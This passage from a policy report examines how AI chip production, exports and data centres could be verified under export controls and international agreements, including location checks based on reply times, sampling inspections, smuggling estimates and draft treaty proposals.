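MERICS takes the breach as a sign that the controls were having an effect, because it showed how much trouble China had making such chips itself. Shipment estimates from SemiAnalysis support that reading. They show Huawei shipping 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those shipments needed roughly two million dies, nearly all of which could in principle have come from TSMC.

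A production account that covered only TSMC would probably have missed the breach. TSMC could have reported every die correctly, because the deception was about who the dies were for. Members would have caught it by tracking the dies to packaging. Sophgo would have had to name a packaging plant, show that the plant had received enough HBM, and then register the finished chips. Within months, members would have noticed that hundreds of thousands of large dies had no matching finished chips.

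Sophgo might have claimed that its product needed no HBM. Inspectors could then have asked for a sample and compared it with the original Ascend 910, which TSMC had made itself. Members would also need a rule that large advanced dies may go only to packaging plants inside the system, since China can package chips on its own. The American due-diligence rule of January 2025 moves in this direction, but it relies on what designers and packaging companies tell the factory and gives other governments no account to check.

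### Inspecting factories without exposing their secrets

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) proposes that inspectors start with things a factory can't easily disguise. EUV machines indicate what kind of chips a factory can make, and the factory's floor area and number of lithography machines limit how many. For AI chips this limit is very loose, about ten times what the four large American designers make, because most of the capacity serves other products. Inspectors could tighten it by taking sample chips partway through production or by staying at the factory permanently.

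Chipmakers have good reasons to resist inspections. A manufacturer's yields reveal its costs, and its order book reveals how many chips each customer plans to sell. Samsung and Intel compete with TSMC, and their home governments would help run the inspections, so a Taiwanese official might reasonably fear that a Korean or American inspector would collect TSMC's trade secrets while counting its chips.

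Inspectors can, however, count what leaves a factory without knowing how it sets its machines. Wasil and colleagues suggest limiting inspectors' access to protect trade secrets, and point out that nuclear inspectors already use numbered seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. An inspector could seal a box of dies at the factory, and a colleague at the packaging plant could check the seal's number and the box's contents. Yields would be harder to protect, because anyone who knows how many wafers went in and how many dies came out can calculate them. The inspectorate would have to keep these figures to itself and tell member governments only whether the counts reconcile.

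Chemical companies have accepted a comparable arrangement. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons tour a plant, draw up an inspection plan, and examine the site and its records. The inspections are more intensive where the chemicals are more dangerous.

Chip inspectors should spend most of their time at the packaging plants. The four American AI chip designers used about 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in 2025 and about 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), so inspectors there would see few other products. At the wafer factory, they would see many phone chips that have nothing to do with the agreement. Apple alone probably uses more wafers from TSMC's 3-nanometre processes than all four AI chip designers combined.

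A secret factory would defeat all these inspections, but Koopmanschap and Barten judge that nobody can build one for frontier AI chips today because it would be too large and complex to hide. They expect that to remain true for some years.

### What members can count from outside

Even without inspectors in a non-member country, members would know how many lithography machines their own companies had sold there and how much HBM they had delivered before the ban. Satellites can show a new chip factory, customs records can show an unusual rise in imports, and a laboratory can take a finished chip apart to see who made its parts, as TechInsights did.

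Epoch AI's work suggests how accurate such counts can be. It estimates how many 3-nanometre wafers TSMC finishes by dividing the company's published revenue from that process by an assumed price of $20,000 per wafer. Its figures for each quarter of 2025 were 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's own estimates. This is good agreement for outsiders, though TSMC's output is unusually easy to estimate because the company publishes revenue by process. But even a 4% error in estimating Nvidia's output would be more than 900,000 H100-equivalents.

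An unexplained remainder can also be a warning. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that the four American designers accounted for all but about 38% of the HBM supply in the last quarter of 2024, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM. The remainder was worth nearly $3 billion, and Samsung's shipments to China that December would account for about half of it. But roughly a third of the supply was already unaccounted for earlier that year, so the remainder rose by only a few percentage points. Epoch AI warns that the remainder also contains errors in its own model and that annual figures are more reliable. An analyst who had not heard about the stockpiling would probably have ignored the rise.

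China's own production is harder to estimate. Members can estimate how many wafers SMIC can process from the machines it bought, but reported yields range from 20% to 40%, so the number of good dies is uncertain by a factor of two. Members also have no delivery records for Chinese HBM or for packages made in Chinese plants. From outside China, they can tell whether it makes hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year or millions, but they could not detect a small breach of an agreed limit.

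### Chips that already exist

A production account covers only new chips. For existing ones, Koopmanschap and Barten start from Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

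Epoch AI's ownership figures are estimates made without seeing the chips. Its *Methodology* explains that they come mostly from dividing up sales. For Microsoft, for example, Epoch AI takes analysts' estimates that the company accounts for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, then checks whether that share is plausible given Microsoft's total investment. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* adds that rented chips are counted as the property of the cloud company, whoever uses them. Inspectors could use the estimates to decide which companies to ask for a declaration and roughly how many chips to expect, but not which buildings to visit. Epoch AI's separate catalogue of large data centres covers only about 15% of the chips.

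Koopmanschap and Barten think that more research could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Many of the untraced chips probably belong to small cloud companies with nothing to hide. Others were smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China this way in 2024 and 2025, so smuggling alone could account for the million.

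The limit also assumes that a chip with a known owner is not hidden. This is a reasonable assumption for Microsoft, but a government that wanted a secret data centre could take chips from its own companies. China's 1.12 million chips are known to be Chinese-owned, but an inspector would still not know where they are.

Scher and Thiergart propose that governments begin by declaring their chips. Inspectors then visit each data centre, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors can also check the count against the site's power capacity. According to Epoch AI's reading of company filings, the American cloud company CoreWeave added about 197,000 GPUs and 290 megawatts (MW) of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per GPU. Epoch AI calculated almost the same figure, 1,454 watts, from Nvidia's server specifications. If a site declared 50,000 H100s but had power and cooling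 for 100,000, inspectors would have a reason to look further.

### Finding a hidden data centre

Some owners will not declare their chips, so members would also have to search for them. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a data centre with about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws roughly 10 MW, is mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide it. Detection becomes much harder below that size.

Large data centres are easier to spot from above than small ones, mainly because of their cooling equipment. A 10 MW data centre may cover only 2,000 square metres, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. This looks unusual because only 3% of American commercial buildings below about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container,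 and its cooling units look like ordinary air conditioning.

Inspectors also have more places to check if they look for smaller data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which inspectors could visit one by one. There are 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much electricity as a data centre of that size.

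Evidence from actual images is limited. In 2025, the researcher Joshua Clymer built a program to identify data centres in satellite images. It recognised every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure is based on this analysis alone, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

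Finding a data centre in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. In *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI told 404 Media that many data centres below 100 MW, which is ten times the proposed limit, attract less reporting and could add up to significant computing power. Epoch AI was searching in the United States, where researchers can read building permits and company statements.

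A government that wants to hide a data centre can build underground, release the heat into a lake or the sea, and generate its own electricity so that no utility has a record. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the largest would be difficult to conceal. They consider this range very uncertain because few people have studied concealment.

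Wasil and colleagues are more hopeful about infrared cameras, because the heat from so many chips is hard to mask. The satellite company SatVu (2025) published a thermal image that it says shows activity inside a large bitcoin-mining site in Texas. But SatVu knew where to point the satellite, and the owner was not hiding anything. Heat and power alone are also weak evidence, because bitcoin mines look much like AI data centres from a distance. The United States has at least 137 of these mines, with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW.

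Insiders may be the best source of information about undeclared chips, since a large secret site needs builders, engineers and suppliers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Wasil and colleagues suggest similar rewards for reporting undeclared data centres. A closed state could still keep its staff from talking.

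Sites of this size would matter because 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about ten months, and 100,000 could do it in about a month. Developers are also getting better at training one model across several sites, so a government could divide its chips among buildings that are each too small to notice. This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer to follow chips from the factory.

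### Why the register should start early

If every new chip enters a register, members have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Until then, each year's production adds to the stock they will have to search for.

That stock is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold about 3 million H100-equivalents between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2024. By January 2026 the world had more than 15 million, including chips from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia's output for 2026 alone is about 23 million. A register that starts in January 2027 will therefore miss more computing power from 2026 than the industry had sold in all the years before.

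Hidden chips lose some of their importance with age, because they break down and because a cluster of old H100s becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power as newer chips arrive. But a hidden cluster could still become more dangerous as training methods improve.

Members could reconstruct part of the missing record later from sales invoices. These would identify the first buyer, but often not the company that bought the chips second-hand or the country where they ended up. Keeping the right records from the start would be cheaper. Governments could already use national law to require TSMC, the memory makers and the chip designers to store a serial number and a buyer for every AI chip, and decide later which inspectors may see the files.

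## Checking where exported chips are

A register of new chips shows members which company received each chip and where that company installed it, but not whether the company later moved the chip. Today's export controls have the same gap. The government approves a sale, but after delivery it mostly has to rely on the buyer's word for where the chips are.

### How many chips reach China

The most quoted estimate of smuggling is that 140,000 AI chips reached China in 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives this as its median estimate, in a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modelled two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, smugglers set up a real cloud company, order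 in bulk from a chip designer or server maker, and forward part of the order. The researchers ran the model many times with different plausible numbers of front companies and order sizes, drawn from press reports where possible. The figure is therefore extrapolated from known cases rather than counted from confirmed ones. The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, repeats the 140,000 without the range.

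CNAS also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls this data patchy and likely unreliable. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 and 2025 combined also has a wide range, with a low end of 300,000 H100-equivalents.

Documented shipments are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade through public records, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. At that price, the 50 shipments would have held fewer than 500 chips. C4ADS counted only chips that the records named, so its total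 is a minimum and leaves out servers that smugglers relabeled as goods such as tea or toys.

Criminal cases suggest the real total is much higher than the trade records show. In November 2025 the US Justice Department indicted a group accused of sending chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. In March 2026 it charged three more people with conspiring to smuggle chips, according to a congressional committee's statement reported by Asianet Newsable. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* values those chips at $2.5 billion. CNAS mentions an order of servers containing 2,400 H100s for $120 million, or $50,000 per chip. At that price, $2.5 billion would buy about 50,000 chips. If prosecutors prove the charge, one scheme moved more than a third of CNAS's median estimate for all of 2024. Another arrest followed on 1 October 2026, over servers worth more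 than $300 million whose paperwork listed Malaysia and Singapore as the destination, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026).

Nvidia has changed its position on whether its AI chips are being diverted. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (quoted in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). In October 2026 the company conceded that some diversion had occurred but called it insignificant compared with the computing power China already had (Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026)). Huang's 2025 claim no longer holds. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls diversion indisputable but says that nobody knows the volume. The newer claim is true only if the real volume is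 near the bottom of the estimates. CNAS calculated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the computing power for training that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10%.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the largest suspected case and resembles the second route in CNAS's model. C4ADS puts its imports of Nvidia hardware at $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025 and says its ultimate owners may have ties to China. El Español cites a Reuters report that a former Megaspeed executive arranged at least $7.5 billion in shipments to Chinese companies. Nobody has confirmed that figure. It is also larger than C4ADS's total for Megaspeed's imports, so the two figures cannot cover the same shipments.

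The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025 and visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials the following month, according to a joint statement described in MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. Nvidia stopped selling to the company that June, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. But the Commerce Department did not put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which requires a licence for anything American the company buys, until 23 November 2026, after a scandal over Nvidia's ties to the company. President Trump defended the delay, saying that acting sooner could have caused "a blow-up with China", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).

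The rule that listed Megaspeed cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not find that any occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says it obeys American export law. More than two years after the investigation began, and seventeen months after officials went to look for the chips, the US government has not said publicly where they are. Other governments could not have judged from this record whether the control was working.

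### Timing a reply from the chip

Location verification is a technical check that an exported chip is where its owner says it is. Satellite navigation works poorly for this because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through the walls of a data centre. Most proposals instead rely on timing a message to the chip and back, a method called delay-based or ping-based verification. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), made the case for this method in 2024.

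The check needs a "landmark" server, a trusted computer at a known place. The server sends the chip a challenge, which is a random number that the chip cannot predict. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. The server verifies the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied, and records how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be:

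maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a server in Singapore gets a valid reply from a chip 10 milliseconds (ms) after sending a request. Light in a vacuum travels 3,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Hong Kong is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 17 ms. The 10 ms reply therefore rules out Hong Kong and all of mainland China. The chip could still be in Kuala Lumpur, Jakarta or Bangkok, which are all within 1,500 km of Singapore.

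The limit allows the owner more distance than the signal could really cover, because light in optical fibre moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum and cables rarely run straight. Delays make the circle larger still. If the chip takes 4 ms to sign and the network adds 2 ms, a chip in the next street gets a limit of 900 km. A slow reply therefore doesn't show whether the chip is far away or the line is busy. But delays can only make a genuine reply slower, so the server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

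This also means that servers have to be close to the chips, especially near China. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there could rule out China only if the chip replied within 1 ms. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that worldwide coverage would require 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each. The total of $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year is small compared with the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2025 budget of $191 million. The firmware update for the chips might cost less than a million dollars. CSET more cautiously describes the cost of a full system as feasible but not trivial. Researchers have already demonstrated the method on H100s, using ordinary servers rented from Google.

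A valid reply shows where a chip is but not who is using it. Chips in Malaysia pass every location test even when a Chinese company rents them, so verifying the limits on remote access requires separate evidence. Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, recommends deeper checks on who owns the buyer, but these take place before a sale and can't monitor the buyer afterwards. Smugglers usually send chips on while they are in transit or in a warehouse, before anyone has plugged them in, and she notes that measuring reply times reveals little about chips at that stage.

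An owner can try to defeat the check in two general ways, by taking the chips offline or by faking their replies. Going offline is easy but noticeable. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a rebuilding.tech proposal by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, points out that a smuggled chip would stop confirming that it is in a permitted country, and officials could then investigate. How much this helps depends on how many chips that were not smuggled also stop replying because they have failed, are in storage or belong to a company with a strict firewall. If 1% of a million exported chips did not reply in a given month, officials would have 10,000 chips to account for.

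Faking replies for thousands of chips would be much harder. Burga thinks perhaps only a hostile state with physical access to the chips could do it, so he would not rely on such features to allow sales to China or Russia. CSET believes the debate has given too little attention to the method's shortcomings. CSET still favours timing over other remote methods, such as video inspection or inventory software, provided inspectors follow up the leads.

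### Inspecting a sample

Inspectors don't have to see every chip. If they have a complete register and pick serial numbers at random, the chance of finding at least one missing chip is:

probability = 1 − (1 − share missing)^(number of checks)

If 1% of the chips are missing, each check has a 99% chance of finding the chip in place. The chance that all 300 checks do so is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. Once a fleet is large, making it larger hardly changes the number of checks needed, so sampling takes relatively little work. However, the number of chips that can go missing unnoticed grows with the fleet, as the last column shows.

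| Share missing | Random checks for 95% probability | Chips missing from a fleet of one million |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 50,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,000 |

If 10,000 H100s went missing, they would already be enough for a large training run. Members would need thousands of checks to catch a smaller loss from a fleet of this size.

The formula also assumes that missing chips are scattered evenly, but smugglers divert whole racks, or everything that one shell company bought, while most data centres lose nothing. If a million chips are supposed to be split equally among 1,000 sites and ten of those sites are empty, the missing share is still 1%. Suppose inspectors save on travel by checking ten chips at each of 30 sites, which again makes 300 checks. Their chance of visiting at least one empty site, and so finding the fraud, is only about 26%. To reach 95%, they would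 have to visit about 260 sites.

Because of this clustering, inspectors can start with new companies that place large orders, countries on known smuggling routes, and sites whose chips have stopped responding. Avellar proposes such a sequence, with timing checks as the first filter and video or on-site inspections when something looks wrong. Video costs less than a visit, but an operator can stage it or generate a false feed with AI.

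Inspectors also need to visit with little warning. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by Rehman (2026), objects that the American bill on chip tracking requires only "periodic" audits, which would let a company that knows the date hide violations before the auditors arrive. Rehman acknowledges having no legal training, but the objection is sound. An operator with notice could also borrow chips for the day to replace missing ones, so inspectors should compare serial numbers as well as count the chips.

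The US government falls far short of this capacity. According to the Atlantic Council, one export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia in 2025, and American end-use inspections have historically reached less than 1% of goods. If that officer inspected one site every working day, the 260 sites in the example would take a full year. CNAS found that smugglers in three reported cases had probably made more than twice what the Bureau spends on enforcement in a year. The administration has requested $450 million for the Bureau for fiscal year 2027, but Avellar does not expect that to close the gap. She suggests that private auditors accredited by the Bureau could carry out some inspections, though no accreditation system exists yet.

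### Requiring verification or rewarding it

A government can require location checks by law, or it can offer easier licences to companies that accept them. The Chip Security Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in May 2025, takes the first approach. Under the text that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026, the commerce secretary would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that is exported or changes hands abroad. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information that their products had reached forbidden users.

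The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) leaves the choice of mechanism open. It accepts periodic on-site audits, timing checks, or a certificate from an American company that it still controls its chips abroad, and it lets the secretary add others. This suits Microsoft, which runs its own data centres and can account for its chips without new technology. But a weak secretary could satisfy the law with paperwork, and evidence from different countries would not be comparable. CSET would allow this flexibility at first, while companies test their methods, and then let the Bureau choose the best one.

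In early December 2026 the bill was in the same defence package as the MATCH Act and had not yet become law. Eastland describes the approved version as requiring "location tracking or inventory monitoring", so timing checks would remain optional.

Burga proposes a conditional version of the Diffusion Rule's licence-free allowance of about 1,700 H100s a year for each company. In less trusted countries the allowance would fall to 200, but it would stay at 1,700 for chips that the government had certified as secure. To be certified, a chip would have to resist tampering, and it would need either a way to show that it had not moved to a forbidden country or a feature that made it less useful there. A smuggler who wanted 10,000 uncertified chips would need 50 shell companies instead of six. Shell companies cost only a few thousand dollars each, so the lower cap would do more to make smuggling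 conspicuous than to make it expensive.

That allowance no longer exists, but the government could write the same exchange into ordinary licences. The Diffusion Rule had a version of it for large data centres. Their operators had to be able to verify that their chips had stayed in the country, and the rule named timing checks as one way to do so. Burga also cites a 2016 rule that exempted data from export controls if the owner encrypted it to a set standard. The large American cloud companies now all advertise that they meet that standard.

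Making location checks mandatory is better for verification, because it leaves smugglers no legal supply of unverified chips to buy. A conditional scheme gives buyers something in return for being watched, which makes it better for diplomacy. A supplier ban would probably need both, with timing checks on every new chip and larger or faster deliveries for countries that also accept inspections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which campaigns for the bill, argues that location checks would let the Bureau approve more exports in any case, because it could distinguish honest buyers from fronts.

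### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence in December 2025 to help customers monitor their chips. It confirmed then that the program could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. On 30 November 2026, the company made the program compulsory for "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States (Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The program uses data from the servers and the delay in their communications, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

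Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 chips so far, a small fraction of what Nvidia will make in 2026 alone. Real cloud companies will install the software first, but a shell company that plans to ship its servers to Shenzhen won't run it, because it never switches the servers on. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia will inspect some sites after delivery but has not disclosed any penalty for refusing. Inspections could catch such a company, but Nvidia would be judging whether its own sale was a mistake.

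### Objections from industry and from Beijing

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia has since undermined that argument. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that of course they could track the chips (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Two weeks after his account appeared, the company made its own tracking software compulsory. The requirements are still partly untested, because nobody has run timing checks on millions of chips whose owners want to cheat.

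Critics also objected that the bill's original deadline of 180 days was too short, since a major change to a chip's design takes two or three years. But James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, says Nvidia's processors already contain the keys that the check needs. IAPS estimates that the work could take as little as six months, and the committee's version of the bill now allows a year.

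Companies worry more about losing customers. A foreign government that suspects that American chips are being used to spy on it might buy Huawei's instead, and the United States would lose both the sale and the ability to track the chips. That risk is small while Huawei can't fill its orders at home, but it will grow if Huawei begins to export in large numbers.

Beijing objects that a tracking feature could hide other functions. In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned Nvidia about the security of its chips, and the company replied that they had no backdoor and no "kill switch", a hidden way to disable a chip remotely. Supporters of location checks respond that timing a signed reply from a chip requires neither a backdoor nor a kill switch. The reply is useful only for working out how far away the chip is, and does not reveal the chip's data or exact position.

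That reply is good on the method but weaker on the law. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund claims that the bill forbids kill switches. The clause it quotes only bars reading the bill as requiring them, so the Commerce Department could still ask for one under other powers. Foster has also announced a stricter proposal for 2027, under which an advanced chip would have to confirm that it held a valid licence before it could connect. A buyer who accepts location checks this year therefore has some reason to fear that the same channel will later be used to disable the chip. Nvidia writes the firmware, and a foreign customer has to trust each update.

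### What a shared system would need

All of these tools send their results to one government. The Chip Security Act also applies only to chips that leave the United States, so it would cover chips in Malaysia but not in Virginia. Other suppliers and buyers would have no reason to treat the results as proof. An international agreement would have to change both who runs the system and who is subject to it.

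The operator of a landmark server could falsify the results. A chip cannot reply faster than light, but the operator records the reply time and could enter any figure. An American operator might report that a Malaysian data centre had failed when it had passed, and a Malaysian operator might do the reverse. CSET wants the Bureau to certify an independent third party to run the servers, partly to avoid conflicts of interest. That would reassure Nvidia's competitors, but a body certified by the US government would not reassure China or even Indonesia. In a joint system, the supplier and the buyer could each put a server in the same building and test the same chips. If their records disagreed, inspectors from both sides would visit the data centre.

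Checking a chip's signature is easy to share because it requires only the chip's public key, which identifies the chip but can't be used to imitate it. Nvidia could give the full list of public keys to a treaty body, which would match it against the serial numbers from the packaging plants. Without that match, a producer could leave some chips off the list and nobody would think to test them.

Members would have to agree on who may see the results, because a complete map of a country's AI chips would be valuable to competitors and could help an air force choose targets. The treaty body could keep the raw measurements and tell governments only how many chips were confirmed to be inside the permitted area, how many were not, and which sites needed a visit. The US government's partners would still learn far more than they do today, though Washington would receive less information than it would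 collect under its own law.

A buyer state would also need some way to check the verification system itself. It could have its own experts examine the firmware and test sample chips to see what they transmit. It could insist on having an official present at every inspection, as Singapore did at Megaspeed in June 2025, and on seeing the evidence before members cut off supplies. The Entity List sets a lower standard of evidence, since the United States can add a company because of a risk. Members might accept that for a single company, but few governments would sign a treaty that let a rival halt their national supply on suspicion.

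Avellar sees export enforcement as a chance to test verification methods that a later international agreement could use, but the test would be only partial. Timing checks suit countries like Malaysia, where the government has no plan to break into the chips and smugglers have limited means. China has the resources to attack the hardware and already holds large numbers of chips that no landmark server has ever contacted. Inspectors could verify Huawei's chips only in person until Huawei gave the chips suitable keys and shared the public ones.

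## Widening a supplier ban into a broader agreement

A supplier ban restricts what other countries can buy, but its founders can still use their own AI chips however they like. The United States, for example, could keep training ever larger models. A broader agreement would have to limit the founders as well, and give the countries they had shut out a reason to accept the same limits. Two published plans differ on who should begin, with one relying on America's allies and the other on a deal between Washington and Beijing.

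### Starting with allies

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes an agreement that would begin with the United States and its democratic allies, which contribute more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain. Members would commit to regulating the most capable AI systems on their own territory, sharing the benefits of those systems, and keeping non-members from obtaining dangerous ones.

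The commitment to regulate makes this broader than a supplier ban, because the suppliers accept limits from the start. These limits would apply only to models with dangerous abilities, such as helping someone engineer a pathogen. Governments would test new models for such abilities and leave the rest to ordinary national policy. A central organisation would write the safety standards, and each member would put them into its own law. To check compliance, the organisation's experts would inspect members, members would review one another, and the most powerful governments would use their intelligence services. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it off from advanced chips and models.

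The shared benefits are meant to attract countries that make neither chips nor leading models. These countries could choose from subsidised access to AI models, help in adapting models to local needs, reserved computing power, training for their own experts, and cash. O'Keefe wants them to help write the terms from the beginning, since some developing countries feel that the IAEA's similar programmes fell short. But a country that received chips or a copy of a model could leave the agreement and keep them. Members could avoid this by keeping the hardware in their own countries and offering access over a network, though the recipient would then depend on the host country.

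Non-members would face export controls on chips, chipmaking machines, large amounts of cloud computing and the weights of dangerous models. O'Keefe expects the arrangement to look much like CoCom at first. As allies came to depend on it, they might ask for formal procedures to stop the strongest members from acting alone. Allies have no such procedures today under the foreign direct product rule.

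O'Keefe leaves open whether only democracies may join, but concedes that a successful Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken the arrangement unless China were a member. He also assumes that private companies do most advanced AI development. This matters because governments would find it harder to impose equally strict rules on their own military projects.

### Starting with the United States and China

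MIRI's draft agreement instead puts the United States and China in charge from the first day (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The two countries form an Executive Council, and either can veto the decisions of the technical body that coordinates inspections. The Council can add members, and countries with particular leverage over AI would be candidates. But South Korea and the Netherlands would begin with much less say than they would have as founders of a supplier ban.

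Members would give up a great deal. Within 120 days they would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and place it in a facility open to inspection. They would need to give 14 days' notice and get the technical body's approval to move AI chips. They would also ban large training runs and research into better training methods, more efficient AI chips and improved chip manufacturing.

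The research ban is a response to an estimate, cited by Scher and colleagues, that the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls threefold each year. After four years at that rate, a permitted training run could produce a model that would have taken 81 times as much computing power when the agreement began.

In return, members could run existing AI models and buy AI chips from one another with a presumption of approval. Each sale of chipmaking machines would need the consent of the whole Council, because a country could join, build factories and then leave. Non-members would face a presumption of denial for both chips and machines. They would also need special authorisation to buy any chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. That rule would be broader than any current export control on AI chips, since it would cover the main processor of every modern phone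 or laptop.

China would gain a veto over the whole agreement and the right to buy Nvidia's best chips for monitored use. But it would have to stop improving its own chips and factories, and the United States could block any sale of lithography machines to it. The research ban would also apply to Nvidia and TSMC, but they would keep their lead.

Scher and colleagues recognise that governments lack the political will to sign this now. They outline six stages, as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation:

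1. The American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to strike first with AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Both governments start tracking chips, declare a limited amount of data and begin research on verification.
2. Senior officials set up secure channels. The two countries exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, including data centre locations and capacities, and announce major training runs in advance. Other countries begin voluntary disclosures.
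3. The two countries lead negotiations on the limits and test ways to verify how chips are used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. Governments use the time it buys to work on making superintelligence safe, and on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power.
6. They put the solutions into practice and develop superintelligence under those safeguards.

Supplier controls appear in a separate list of steps that governments could take today, not among these stages. The list includes tracking chips, coordinating export controls and keeping the advanced chip supply chain in a small group of countries. A supplier ban would therefore fit best as preparation for the first stage. But a Chinese official would see keeping the supply chain in a small group of countries as an effort to hold China back, just before the United States asked for China's trust.

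### Countries that stay outside

The obvious objection to any such agreement is that other countries would keep developing AI while members held back. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which wrote the draft, first proposes making membership worthwhile. Members would offer newcomers computing power on their clusters, and the founders would pay most of the early cost of monitoring, which smaller countries could not easily afford.

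Countries that still refused to join would lose access to chips and manufacturing inputs, and members would block AI services developed there. Such a block could work against a known company, but not against a foreign model built into another product. The chips these countries already owned would gradually fail or become obsolete.

Members would also forbid their citizens and companies to help with banned research anywhere in the world. Researchers who moved abroad to continue it would risk arrest, while those who stopped could get funded positions in safer work.

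The argument about chips is the strongest part of this answer, but it depends on China having joined. The MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that an outsider could hardly make state-of-the-art AI hardware if China, the United States and their close allies were members. A supplier ban leaves out China, the one country already building its own supply chain. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

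The founders of a supplier ban therefore could not halt their own largest training runs for long while China stayed outside it, so a cap on training would have to wait until China accepted one too. They could adopt safety rules like O'Keefe's straight away, because those rules do not stop development in general.

### How much computing power the plans allow

The table compares the limits in the two plans with those in American export rules.

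| Plan or rule | Limit on training | Limit on chips |
|---|---|---|
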